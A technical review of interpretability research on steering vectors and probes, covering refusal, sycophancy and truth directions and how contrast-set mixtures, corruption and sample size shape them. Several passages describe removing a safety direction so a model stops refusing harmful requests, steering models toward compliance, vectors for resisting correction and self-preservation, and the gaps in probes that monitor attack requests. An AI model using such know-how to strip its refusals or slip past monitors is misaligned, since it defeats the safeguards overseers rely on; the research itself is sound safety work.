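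A small steering step changes a score, such as the probability of refusing, by the dot product of the steering vector with the score's gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest. Two vectors therefore differ in effect only to the extent that the difference between them lies along that gradient. Xu and Sun use this to show that the effects of two vectors of equal length and cosine c can differ by at most √(2(1 − c)) times the effect of the best possible vector of that length. The factor is 0.20 at a cosine of 0.98, 0.45 at 0.9 and 1.26 at 0.2. For small steps, a high cosine therefore guarantees similar effects, but vectors with a low cosine may also have similar effects.

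Their vectors for Kantian and utilitarian ethics, which steered almost alike, fall between these cases. The small part that distinguishes them corresponds to a cosine of 0.84 to 0.90, so the limit left room for a real difference. At the lower of two strengths, the two vectors produced word-for-word the same response in 19 to 59% of cases, depending on the model. (In the model with the highest figure, most of those responses also matched the unsteered one.)

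The request to apply some ethical framework dominates both vectors and also appears in vectors for three other frameworks. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, built the same way, had less in common. At twice its natural length, each pushed the text toward its own tone in all three models, so this construction doesn't always make competing vectors interchangeable.

### Refusals matched for topic and wording

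Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, avoid the shared negatives. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, each set built on one template, such as a question about how to find someone's phone number. One prompt asks about a target that doesn't exist, so the model cannot know the answer. Another asks about a real but sensitive target. Each has its own control, with a target the model can reasonably help with. The researchers kept only the sets in which all six of their models refused the first two prompts and answered both controls. The models were versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, each with and without extra training in the two kinds of refusal.

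Subtracting each control from its own refusal prompt cancels most of the topic and template. The resulting directions for knowledge and safety refusals had a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79. In standard Gemma-2-9B it was 0.71, well above the average of 0.42 that Joad and colleagues found between their two families in the same model. Differences between the prompts, rather than between the refusals, may therefore explain part of the gap in the 11-group data. The comparison is rough because the categories differ and Son and colleagues picked the layer with the highest cosine.

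Son and colleagues also test separately whether the template explains the similarity of the refusals, but this test is less convincing than the subtraction. The activations of the two refusal prompts were less similar than those of the two controls at every layer in every model, and they conclude that the template doesn't explain the refusals' similarity. But the controls share the template too, so a strong template effect would also make them highly similar.

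The two directions have a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79, so about 85 to 90% of each one's squared length lies along the line midway between them, and the rest is specific to one kind of refusal. This split doesn't show that the model uses the two parts differently, because any two vectors with a positive cosine have a "shared part" in this sense. When Son and colleagues translated the directions into the words they make more likely, the shared part favored "sorry" and "regret", while the difference between the directions separated words like "presently" from words like "illegal" and "privacy". The component specific to knowledge refusals stayed near zero through most of the network and emerged only in the last layers. Son and colleagues infer that the model selects refusal first and the reason for it afterward.

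The steering results partly support this account. Adding either direction generally made the models refuse more control prompts, though the effect was strong in the retrained Llama and weak in the retrained Gemma. In one example, adding only the specific part changed the stated reason for refusing from ignorance to safety, or the reverse.

Probes transferred unequally between the two kinds of refusal, which a cosine cannot show. A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 81 to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63% accurate on safety refusals. Son and colleagues suggest that safety refusals rely more on the shared part. But the midway line is equally close to both mean directions by construction, so the asymmetry must come from something else, such as the spread of the activations, the probe's weights or its threshold.

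### A core of shared features

Joad and colleagues looked for features common to all 11 groups with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, in this case one of 16,384 features. For each group, they ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. At layer 20, any two groups shared between 767 and 977 of their top 1,000 features, against about 61 expected by chance. GPT-4's labels for the shared features include terms such as prohibited content and disinformation. Features that belong to only some groups concern topics such as harassment or requests to transcribe audio.

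This overlap probably makes the shared core look larger than it is. The groups share most of their negative examples, and few features in a sparse autoencoder are active at once, so a list of 1,000 may include many that barely separate refusal from compliance. The meaning of a shared feature can also change with the data. GPT-4 described one as related to harmful public messages when given examples from all the benchmarks, and to unsupported media formats when given examples only from CoCoNot.

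Removing a direction is a more direct test. Joad and colleagues removed a single safety direction from Gemma's activations and gave the model prompts it had previously refused. It no longer refused any of the requests about crimes, hate speech or inappropriate topics. It still refused 34 to 45% of the prompts in the four non-safety groups, so those refusals depended only partly on the safety direction. A shared core with specific additions would produce this result, while fully separate directions would have left the non-safety refusals intact. But the result depends heavily on which safety prompts are used to extract the direction. Removing the direction extracted from the general safety group ended only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals on a mixed test set.

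### Agreement and praise

The forms of sycophancy have more clearly distinct directions. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) distinguish three behaviors: sycophantic agreement, in which the model endorses a false claim although it knows the right answer; genuine agreement with a true claim; and effusive praise of the user. They computed a direction for each behavior in each of nine datasets of arithmetic and simple facts, then took the main component across datasets.

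In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement are almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine falls to 0.07 by layer 25, then rises partway back from layer 30. The praise direction has a cosine below 0.2 with both at every layer. The researchers found the same pattern in four other models. The angle between two variants thus depends on the layer, and a researcher who extracts the vectors only at layer 8 would miss the difference between the two kinds of agreement.

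Steering also mainly affected the targeted behavior. On average across layers, adding the sycophantic-agreement vector to Qwen3-30B changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points and changed the rates of the other two behaviors by no more than about 1 point each. Vennemeyer and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model represents the behaviors separately.

For the two kinds of agreement, another reading fits as well. Suppose the model represents agreeing with the user by a vector g, and giving a correct answer by a perpendicular vector t. Genuine agreement then points along g + t and sycophantic agreement along g − t. Their cosine is

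(|g|² − |t|²) / (|g|² + |t|²).

If t is 7% as long as g, the cosine between the two directions is 0.99. If t grows to 93% of the length of g, as it might once the model has computed the answer, the cosine falls to 0.07. The two directions would then be nearly perpendicular but still share a large component, because each would have a cosine of about 0.7 with g.

This model also predicts selective steering, so selective steering doesn't settle whether the forms have different directions. When the user's claim is true, adding g − t pushes the language model both toward agreeing and toward a wrong answer, and the two effects roughly cancel. Genuine agreement also started at its maximum in these tests, so it could not rise.

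The evidence for a separate direction is stronger for praise, whose direction is nearly perpendicular to those of both kinds of agreement at all depths. Adding the praise vector to Qwen3-30B changed the rate of praise by 9.3 points and the agreement rates by at most 0.4 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, it changed the rate of praise by 38.8 points, with a side effect of 7.9 points.

The separation between the two kinds of agreement weakens in less controlled conversations. On a benchmark in which users press a false belief over several turns, the sycophantic-agreement vector made Qwen give in earlier, while the genuine-agreement vector had little effect on when it gave in. But both vectors raised the number of reversals by similar amounts, 0.14 per conversation for sycophantic agreement and 0.10 for genuine agreement.

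### Three motives for agreeing

Even sycophantic agreement may come in several forms. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) tested Gemma-2-9B on 948 situations in which someone presses it to agree. A system prompt told the model to play a person who is warm, seeks approval or fears conflict. For each situation, the researchers subtracted the model's activation under a neutral persona from its activation under the assigned one.

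At layer 18, the warm and conflict-averse directions had a cosine of 0.87. The approval-seeking direction had a cosine of 0.75 with the warm direction and 0.63 with the conflict-averse one. Jain and colleagues also compared how the differences varied from one situation to the next. The leading dimensions of this variation were almost parallel in all three modes and accounted for about 40% of the variance. The modes differed in dimensions that each accounted for less variance. In their view, this is why a single sycophancy vector can make a model more or less sycophantic but cannot select a particular motive.

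All three modes share the neutral persona as their negative, so by the same triangle argument, that alone would produce a cosine of 0.5. The observed values are higher, though only slightly for approval-seeking and conflict avoidance. Linear probes told the modes apart perfectly from layer 14 on, but the system prompts differ, so a probe could be detecting which prompt the model had read. When situations written to evoke each motive replaced the personas, the probes still reached 96.7% at layer 18. The situations also differ in wording, however, and Jain and colleagues concede that the probes may pick up regularities in the text. They haven't yet tested whether steering can turn one mode into another.

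### What a shared core means for the mix

A common core changes what the shares of a contrast set can do. Take two variant directions of equal length and write them as d₁ = s + e and d₂ = s − e, where s is their average and e is half their difference. With shares w₁ and w₂, the pooled direction is

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ = s + (w₁ − w₂)e.

The shares don't affect s at all. They determine how much of e remains, which is 80% at 90/10 and nothing at 50/50.

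For the matched refusals of Son and colleagues, a typical cosine of 0.75 makes e about 38% as long as s, so the specific part of a 90/10 vector would be about 30% as long as the core. If the decision to refuse depends mostly on s and the stated reason on e, the researcher's vector would make a model refuse breakfast questions about as readily as a balanced vector would. It would also shift the stated reason toward safety, so a model with no information about what the user ate might refuse on ethical grounds.

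The directions for agreement and praise are much less similar, with a cosine below 0.2. A sycophancy vector extracted from 90% agreement examples and 10% praise examples would have a cosine of at most about 0.30 with the praise direction, so the mix could determine whether steering affects praise at all.

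## What happens to a steering vector when the mix is changed on purpose?

To see what the 10 breakfast questions do to a refusal vector, a researcher could keep the set at 100 pairs, raise the share of breakfast questions from 0 to 50% in steps, and measure at each step how well the vector steers each kind of refusal. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. It holds the size of a contrast set fixed, replaces a growing fraction of it, and tests the vector on both the original behavior and the one mixed in. But the behavior mixed in is a different one, such as seeking wealth in a set about seeking power, so the results are only indirect evidence about mixing two forms of the same behavior. Experiments that change the topic of the examples, their answer labels or their source are also indirect evidence.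 None of these experiments varies the shares of sub-behaviors at a fixed size and scores each sub-behavior separately.

### Replacing part of a contrast set

Anderson and colleagues took six behaviors from Anthropic's multiple-choice evaluation sets: coordinating with other AIs, preferring immediate rewards, seeking power, seeking wealth, wanting to survive and resisting correction. Each set has 1,000 contrast pairs. They used 800 to compute the vector and 200 to test it. The models were Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), Mistral (7 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion).

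In each experiment, the researchers altered up to 40% of the training pairs. They either replaced the pairs with strings of random characters, swapped their positive and negative labels, or replaced them with pairs from one of the other five behaviors. Their score is the gap between the model's logits (the raw values behind its probabilities) for the answer that shows the behavior and the answer that doesn't. They tuned the steering strength once, on the clean vector, and kept it fixed, so a vector that gets shorter also steers more weakly.

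Because they replaced whole pairs, every kind of example kept the same share among positives and negatives. That leaves only the weighted average at work. If a fraction ε of the pairs now has an average difference r instead of the original d, the new vector is

(1 − ε)d + εr.

For random text, r is about zero, since random positives and random negatives have the same mean. The vector becomes (1 − ε)d, which is shorter but points the same way. For swapped labels, r is −d, so the vector becomes (1 − 2ε)d, which shrinks twice as fast and would vanish at 50%. Only pairs from another behavior change the vector's direction.

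The table shows the formula's results for these cases, assuming the foreign differences are as long as the original ones and ignoring noise. The last two rows use the most opposed pair of behaviors that Anderson and colleagues highlight (coordinating with other AIs and resisting correction) and the most similar pair (coordinating with other AIs and seeking power). "Remaining length" is the part of the new vector that lies along the clean one.

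| Replacement pairs | Cosine with clean vector, 20% replaced | 40% replaced | Remaining length, 20% replaced | 40% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Swapped labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Opposed behavior (cosine −0.67) | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Similar behavior (cosine 0.80) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The measured vectors followed this pattern. Random text shortened the vector but barely changed its angle, and in most cases it had little effect on steering. Swapped labels shortened the vector much more, and steering became clearly worse once more than about 20% of the set had swapped labels. Anderson and colleagues point out that retuning the steering strength would undo nearly all of this damage, because the vector still points the same way. Pairs from another behavior changed the vector's length and turned it toward that behavior.

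### What the 10 to 20% tolerance covers

Steering continued to work well until foreign or faulty pairs made up 10 to 20% of the set. The reason, from the formula, is that replacing 20% of the pairs mostly shortens the vector and changes its direction little. Its cosine with the clean vector is at least 0.98 in every row of the table.

Steering also tolerates some error in the vector's angle. In a separate test, the researchers added artificial outliers directly in activation space, making up 30% of the data, and placed them to rotate the vector by a chosen angle. Steering weakened as the angle grew, but the results varied widely between random directions, and some rotated vectors steered better than the clean one. This fits the earlier point about gradients, since rotating a vector does little harm if the component it gains doesn't affect the score.

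The tolerance applies to the behavior that makes up most of the set. The researcher's 10 breakfast questions will hardly spoil the vector for the 90 bomb requests, but how well it works for breakfasts depends on how similar the two behaviors are. In the formula, a vector from 80% of one behavior and 20% of another has a cosine of 0.87 with the less common behavior if the two are similar (cosine 0.80), but −0.49 if they are opposed (cosine −0.67).

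Anderson and colleagues measured the effect on the behavior with the smaller share of the mix. When they mixed opposed behaviors in Llama, steering toward the original one weakened and the score for the added one rose. The formula suggests that much of this rise may come from the vector no longer steering away from the added behavior. The clean vector for coordinating with other AIs has a cosine of −0.67 with resisting correction, so it steers away from that behavior. With 40% of the set replaced, the cosine is about zero. In Mistral and OLMo, the score for resisting correction didn't rise in this test, although steering toward coordination weakened much as it had in Llama. The researchers describe such differences between models as rare.

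With similar behaviors, the changes were smaller and less regular, and in several cases the mixed vector steered the original behavior better than the clean one. Anderson and colleagues suspect that a set of related concepts generalizes better. That would favor mixing sub-behaviors, but there are simpler explanations. The added differences may be longer, which would raise the effective steering strength, or the mixed vector may happen to be rotated in a helpful direction, as some of the artificially rotated vectors were. Comparing vectors of equal length would show whether length explains the improvement.

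The similar pairs are probably the better guide to sub-behaviors, because their cosine of 0.80 is close to the 0.70 to 0.79 that Son and colleagues found between safety and knowledge refusals. The opposed pairs resemble a rarer case, such as a set where the model favors the right answer on most questions and the wrong one on the rest.

Steering with a corrupted vector barely changed the models' scores on a 100-question test of general knowledge, so this test would not have exposed the bad data. When the researchers repeated two of the experiments with 8,068 training pairs instead of 800, the corruption did about as much harm as before, and only the variation between runs shrank, as the algebra predicts.

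### Averages that discount outliers

If a few odd examples can distort a mean, one remedy is to give them less weight. Anderson and colleagues tried several robust estimators that do this, and the best was Lee and Valiant's, from 2022. It defines a central region around the ordinary mean, reduces the weight of each example outside that region according to how far out it lies, and then takes the weighted average. Anderson and colleagues applied it to the positives and the negatives separately, then subtracted one result from the other.

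With up to 30% random text in the dataset, this vector steered as well as one from the clean examples alone. With swapped labels, it recovered much of the lost length, and with opposed behaviors, it removed most of the effect on both behaviors. It barely reduced steering performance on clean data. The other estimators mostly gave the same vector as the ordinary mean, and some found no outliers. The researchers attribute this to activations that don't follow a normal distribution and to datasets with fewer examples than dimensions.

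When the behaviors are similar, the robust estimate can be worse than the ordinary mean. When pairs about seeking power replaced part of a set about seeking wealth, the robust vector ended up closer to seeking power than the ordinary mean was. The estimator uses only each example's distance from the center, and when two groups overlap, the farthest examples may be the ones that belong in the set.

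A small example in one dimension shows how this happens. Suppose the good examples lie at −6, −3, 0, 3 and 6, so their true mean is 0, and three foreign examples all lie at 2. The ordinary mean of the eight is 0.75. A simplified version of Lee and Valiant's rule gives full weight to every example within 3 of that mean, and a weight of 3 divided by its distance to any example farther out. The foreign examples keep their full weight. The good examples at −6, −3 and 6 lose some of theirs, and −6 loses the most because the foreign examples have pulled the mean away from it. The new mean is 1.08, which is farther from the true mean than 0.75 was.

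A robust mean could do harm when the dataset mixes sub-behaviors, even if it works as intended. It discounts a minority of examples that lie away from the rest, and 10 breakfast refusals among 90 refusals about bombs may be such a minority. Discounting them would move the 90/10 vector closer to a 100/0 vector. The researcher would first have to decide whether the minority is an error or a form of the behavior that the vector should cover, because no estimator can determine this from distances alone.

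### Filtering out a planted topic

Xenos and colleagues deliberately skewed the topics in their dataset, which nearly halved the steering score. They could repair the vector by subtracting the topic direction, but only because they had introduced the skew themselves and knew which topic to remove. Their method, contrastive covariance steering, needs no topic labels. It uses examples of other concepts to identify which directions are unreliable.

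The method first averages the activations for each concept and takes the mean of those averages as a common center. The raw steering vector runs from this center to the target concept's average. Next, for every concept, it computes a scatter matrix, which gives the average squared distance of that concept's activations from the center along any chosen direction. It then forms

A = S(target) − r × (average S of the other concepts),

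where r sets how strongly variation in the other concepts counts against a direction. The leading eigenvectors of A are the perpendicular directions along which the target's scatter exceeds the penalty by the most. The method keeps the top few, between 1 and 32 in the main experiments, and projects the raw vector onto them. Everything else in the vector disappears.

Suppose a raw vector is (2, 1), with the concept as the first dimension and the topic as the second. Along the concept axis, the target concept's scatter is 5 and the other concepts' average scatter is 1. Along the topic axis, these values are 2 and 4, because texts about any concept vary in topic. With r = 1, the differences are 4 and −2, so the method keeps only the concept axis and the vector becomes (2, 0).

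On the skewed dataset, projection lowered the vector's cosine with the topic from 0.849 to 0.071 and raised its score from 0.306 to 0.543. The new score is 88% of the projected vector's score on the balanced set, and close to the score the researchers got by deleting the topic direction themselves. This test covers only ten concepts and one planted confound. On the full set of 50 AxBench concepts, with no planted skew, projection raised the score of ordinary difference-in-means by 0.28 to 0.36 points in three models, which suggests that ordinary datasets already contain many confounds. A prompt asking the model to include the concept still scored higher than any steering method on this benchmark.

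The method needs only a few other concepts for comparison. In a separate test on 20 concepts, five to ten comparison concepts gave most of the benefit. The score peaked at 20 comparison concepts and fell slightly at 50.

A skewed mix of sub-behaviors is a different problem, and the formula for A suggests that the projection would not solve it. Refusals for safety and refusals for ignorance differ along some direction. If other concepts vary little along that direction, the method tends to keep it, because the target's own variation there counts toward keeping it. The projection removes what refusals share with unrelated texts, but it does not bring a 90/10 mix of refusals closer to 50/50.

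### When every failure has the same label

A researcher can also skew a set unintentionally by sorting examples according to whether the model answered them correctly. Yuan and Vlachos (2026) report a severe case in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*. They gave language models a premise and a second statement and asked whether the premise entails or contradicts the statement. For example, "Alice is married to Bob" entails "Bob is married to Alice" and contradicts "Alice is married to Alice." A 1-billion-parameter Llama model answered "entailment" almost every time, so it got 99.7% of the entailments right and none of the 4,957 contradictions.

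To repair this, Yuan and Vlachos subtracted the mean activation of the model's failures from the mean activation of its successes. The result should point toward better reasoning, but the two groups also differed in the label the model gave. According to an appendix, both groups consisted of contradictions, 100 that the model got right with worked examples in its prompt and 100 that it got wrong. Every success therefore ended in the word "contradiction" and every failure in "entailment", so the vector contains the whole difference between these labels. The main text describes the successes as nearly all entailments and the failures as nearly all contradictions, but the appendix version fits the vector's effect better.

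The researchers first tested the repair by adding the vector only on the contradiction questions, where accuracy rose from 0 to 100%. When they then added it on 500 entailment questions, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now labeled 298 of them as contradictions.

Other tests also suggest that the vector mainly changes the final word. Adding it only at the label gave the full improvement, while adding it only during the reasoning before the label gave none. Raising the label's logit directly, without a steering vector, produced identical accuracy on three other reasoning benchmarks. A principal component of the same activations was similarly harmful, lowering accuracy on entailments to 44.2%, so the problem comes more from the data than from the use of means.

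If Yuan and Vlachos's table is right, part of the collapse comes from steering too strongly. The table lists perfect accuracy on the source benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1, with a collapse only at 1.5, the strength they used for the main test. But this conflicts with their statement that no strength restores performance on the contradictions without hurting performance on the entailments.

One proposal is to balance successes and failures within each class so that the label cancels. In the identity, this makes the label's two shares equal. But balancing requires the model to produce examples for all four groups. This model produced no correct contradictions without help and only about 30 wrong entailments among 11,427, so one group was empty and another nearly empty.

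The same problem arises when a researcher collects refusals by sorting a model's own replies. Suppose the model refuses nearly every request about bombs and makes up an answer to nearly every question about breakfast. The "refused" group will then be almost entirely about bombs, and the "complied" group almost entirely about breakfast. Even if the set contains equal numbers of each, the vector will mostly separate the two topics.

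### Refusal vectors from seven sources

In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) varied the source of the examples while keeping their number fixed. They built one refusal vector from each of seven safety datasets, using 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers per dataset. They tested the vectors on Tülu-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are both built on the same Llama 3.1 base. All vectors had the same length, so length could not affect the comparison.

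Steerability is the share of prompts on which a vector can flip the model's behavior at some strength without garbling the reply. It is averaged over two tasks, making the model comply with harmful requests and making it refuse harmless ones. The measure is lenient because a prompt counts if any strength works. Even so, scores across the seven sources ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 in Tülu and from 0.67 to 0.96 in Llama.

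The vector from Do-Not-Answer scored lowest in both models. In Tülu, it made the model refuse every harmless request but comply with only 46% of the harmful ones, so the whole loss came from the second task. Some of the refusals in this dataset are of a different kind, such as the reply that an AI has no feelings and so cannot love or hate anyone. The mix of sub-behaviors may therefore differ between sources, but Bodin and colleagues did not sort the refusals by kind, so it is unknown whether the mix affected the result.

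Three of the seven sources belong to Tülu's fine-tuning data, and their average score was 0.07 higher than that of the others. This is weak evidence for the expectation that a model's own fine-tuning data gives the best vectors, because the same three led by 0.09 in Llama, which has no known overlap with any of the seven. Another source, "CoCoNot, left out", consists of CoCoNot examples that Tülu's fine-tuning data omitted. Its vector did as well as the one from the included examples, 0.928 against 0.924. This comparison tests whether it matters that the model trained on the examples, so it does not show what happens when a pooled contrast set lacks one of its sources.

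Mixing the sources gave good results more reliably than using the same number of examples from one source. Ten vectors, each built from 128 refusals and 128 compliant answers drawn at random from the combined pool, averaged 0.966 in Tülu and 0.943 in Llama, while the seven single-source vectors averaged 0.92 and 0.86. The best single source, WildGuardMix, still beat the mixed average in both models, but a researcher who doesn't know in advance which source is best would do better with the mixture.

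The choice of negatives also mattered. The negatives for the CoCoNot vector were compliant answers from a part of the dataset outside Tülu's fine-tuning data. When Bodin and colleagues took both the refusals and the compliant answers from the fine-tuning data, steerability fell from 0.924 to 0.658 in Tülu and from 0.867 to 0.552 in Llama.

Finally, one of their selections accidentally drew its refusals and compliant answers from the source datasets in different proportions. They ranked the pooled examples by scores that estimate whether a model has seen a text in training, and built vectors from the 128 highest-ranked refusals and the 128 highest-ranked compliant answers. With one of these scores in Llama, 29 of the refusals but 74 of the compliant answers came from the dataset WildJailbreak, while 41 of the refusals but only 5 of the compliant answers came from CoCoNot. The vector therefore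 also contrasts the two sources. Its cosine with the vector from the whole pool was 0.646, compared with 0.972 for random draws, and its steerability was 0.489.

This looks like the effect of the identity's confound term, but the selection had a second problem besides the mismatch. Within individual datasets, where sources cannot mix, selecting by the same score gave refusals whose activations were unusually close to those of compliant answers, which by itself weakens the contrast. In Tülu, the vectors from some selections had a cosine as low as 0.81 with the whole-pool vector, yet steered as well as those from random draws.

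## Does covering more forms help more than adding examples?

After the first hundred or so examples, a researcher collecting refusals usually gains more by looking for kinds the dataset lacks than by adding bomb requests, which are easy to find. Steering vectors change little after about 100 pairs from the same source. Probes can keep improving well beyond that, mainly for concepts where training on one variant does little to help the probe detect the others.

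### How many pairs a steering vector needs

The differences in a contrast set scatter around their mean. Let s² be their total variance, summed over all dimensions and divided by the squared length of the mean. A vector from n pairs then has a cosine of about

1 / √(1 + s²/n)

with the vector that unlimited data from the same source would give. The term s²/n shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as in Wenkmann and Garreau's theorem. With s² = 24, a single pair gives a cosine of 0.20, 10 pairs give 0.54, 100 give 0.90 and 1,000 give 0.99. Most of the improvement comes early.

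This value of s² roughly matches the convergence Braun measured on typical datasets. When the pairs agree more closely in direction, s² is smaller and fewer pairs are enough. Braun found that such datasets also steer more reliably, so if a vector converges slowly, the behavior may steer badly however many pairs are used. The prompt's wording also matters. When the prompt contained an instruction to show the behavior, with or without worked examples, and Braun recorded the activation just before the answer, 10 pairs were enough for a cosine above 0.95 on most datasets.

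Vectors can converge quickly and still differ between prompt types. For the same behavior, Braun's vectors from seven prompt types had pairwise cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Some of this variation arises because some prompts stop before the answer and others include it, and the model computes different things at those two points. On a common test format, the seven types of vector steered about equally well on average, and none was consistently the best.

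Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, measured how well the vectors steered the model, rather than the angle. They built vectors for personality traits and safety-related behaviors in Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. On new questions from the same multiple-choice source, vectors from 160 pairs did almost exactly as well as vectors from 800, and adding more pairs helped less from about 80 onward. Steering with vectors from very small sets damaged the model's general abilities. It lowered the larger model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 60% with a single pair and 9% with five, though the drop was still 8% with 89.

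Hao and colleagues then wrote 540 questions that users might ask, some with two options to choose between and some open-ended. The vectors made no obvious difference on these questions. More pairs from the multiple-choice source would hardly have helped, because the vectors had already converged. Vectors in another format, each built from a single pair of written descriptions of the behavior, did not work on these questions either. But one pair gives a very noisy vector, so this result doesn't show what a larger set in another format would do.

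Extra pairs may still help with strong steering. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that vectors from larger sets can be multiplied by larger factors before the text becomes incoherent, though they illustrate this with only one persona, a vegan. Part of the effect may come from the length of the vectors, since noise makes an average longer. With s² = 24, a vector from 10 pairs is about 1.8 times as long as the noise-free one, so multiplying it by 5 pushes the activations about as far as multiplying the noise-free vector by 9, and much of that push is noise. Bas and Novak saw the raw difference shrink as their sets grew, as this calculation predicts. Comparing vectors of equal length would show how much of the benefit remains.

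*ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi et al., 2026) provides only weak evidence that the number of pairs hardly matters. It steers by rotating activations within a subspace built from one plane per trait. The first axis of each plane is the difference-in-means, and the second is the leading principal component of the pair differences. With 10, 50 and 150 pairs, the average scores for a single conversational tone were 6.88, 6.89 and 6.84 out of 10. However, *ORBIT* varied the number of pairs only for the second axis, which it reports hardly affects the output, and kept the difference-in-means axis the same.

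### Where the advice to favor breadth comes from

Much of the case for breadth comes from research on truth probes. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to tell correct answers from incorrect ones in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. A logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions, was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, barely above guessing. Asking the model directly whether each answer was correct gave 63% on those eight.

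Liu and colleagues then trained on up to 41 datasets from 14 tasks, including sentiment analysis, reading comprehension and fact checking. They tested on the same eight datasets, which covered three kinds of task absent from training (summarization, sentence completion and short factual questions). Logistic regression now reached 69% accuracy and difference-in-means 70%. Accuracy generally rose as they added tasks.

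They did not hold the total size fixed while doing so. Each dataset contributed up to 800 training examples, so the pool could grow from 800 examples to 32,800, and the rise in accuracy could in principle come from either breadth or count. (In that experiment they did limit how many places in the model a probe could read from, so that broader training would not also mean a larger probe.)

A second experiment gives strong evidence that covering more forms helps more than adding examples. Probes trained on only 10 examples from each of 41 datasets did about as well as probes trained on 800 from each. Those 410 examples are probably fewer than the TruthfulQA probe was trained on, yet the probes scored roughly 70%, compared with 54% for the TruthfulQA probe. They did benefit from some additional data, because Liu and colleagues also used 100 validation examples per dataset to choose which of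 the model's attention heads the probe should read. TruthfulQA may also be an unusually poor dataset to train on alone, given how its questions were chosen.

The same work shows that the benefit of covering a variant depends on how one computes the direction. When Liu and colleagues added training examples from the dataset they were testing on, logistic regression improved from 71% to 79%, but difference-in-means improved only from 70% to 72%. This is because one dataset among more than 40 has a share of about 2% in the weighted average, so it can hardly move the mean even if it contains hundreds of examples. A trained probe can give those examples more weight if it still misclassifies them. Later work has cast doubt on whether the probes trained on this pooled data had found one general truth direction.

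*Activation Oracles* (2025) compares breadth and count more cleanly, but for a different kind of tool. It trains language models to answer questions about activations in plain words. The narrow training mix had 400,000 examples of question answering and classification. A broader mix added a task about predicting the surrounding text, and it did better on most measures even when cut to the same size. The full broad mix of a million examples did best. Breadth and count both helped, but a language model has far more to learn than a linear probe.

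Kramár and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They argue that probes generalize broadly only if they are suitably designed and trained on diverse data. They tested on nine kinds of input and trained on five of these, including short attacks, attacks spread over several turns, and harmless requests that look suspicious. They deliberately left long inputs out of the training data because training on them takes more than ten times the resources for similar results.

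Instead, they changed how the probe combines token scores. Suppose each harmful token scores 1 and every other token scores 0. Ten harmful tokens give an average of 0.1 in a 100-token prompt and 0.001 in a 10,000-token prompt, so a probe that averages will miss the long attack. A probe that takes the highest score gives 1 in both cases. For long prompts, then, a better probe design could replace training examples of that form. Jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's safeguards, remained a problem, and so did multi-turn conversations, even though the training data included those.

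### Learning curves for three concepts

None of this work explains why breadth should help more for one concept than for another. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, examined the question with three concepts that a company might want to monitor:

- whether a situation is high-stakes, tested on chatbot conversations, clinical notes, doctor-patient dialogues and tool-using agents
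- whether a reply could harm someone, tested on four sets of replies, including advice on everyday dilemmas
- whether a reply follows the user's instruction, tested on six sets that each contain a different failure, such as refusing a harmless question, contradicting a supplied document or answering the previous question again

There are 14 test distributions in total, each counted as one variant of its concept. Four language models wrote the training conversations. Checkervarty trained linear probes on 10 to 590 of these conversations, mostly using activations from Google's Gemma-3-27B, and repeated the training at each size with eight random draws.

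The generating models used two prompts. The general prompt defined the concept and gave an example. The detailed prompt also described the variants in the test and asked for each in turn. The table shows the probes' AUROC, averaged over the test distributions and the four generating models.

| Concept | General prompt, 80 samples | General, 590 | Detailed prompt, 80 samples | Detailed, 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
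| High-stakes situation | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Harmful reply | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Instruction followed | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

For high-stakes situations, 80 samples that covered the test variants worked better than 590 general ones. For harmful replies, neither the number of samples nor their coverage made much difference. Instruction following needed both more samples and better coverage, and 80 targeted samples did only as well as 590 general ones. The detailed prompt that listed the variants also allowed longer conversations in more varied formats, so the list may not be the only reason for its advantage.

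To compare the curves, Checkervarty fitted each with the function

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)⁻ᵏ),

where A(n) is the AUROC with n samples, L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches and k is its steepness. The remaining parameter, m, is the half-gain size. At n = m the fraction equals one half, so m is the number of samples that delivers half of the total improvement. If a probe starts at 0.5, approaches 0.9 and has m = 20, it reaches 0.7 with 20 samples. With k = 1 it reaches 0.82 with 80.

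The median half-gain size was 22 samples for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction following. The test distribution accounted for 42 to 45% of the variation in log m, mostly through differences between concepts. The generating model, the prompt and the probed model together accounted for less than 10%.

### Why one concept needs more samples

Instruction following might need more data because each of its variants is harder to learn, or because learning one variant helps little with the others. To distinguish these explanations, Checkervarty trained three probes for each variant: one on that variant alone, one on the mixed set, and one on the mixed set without that variant.

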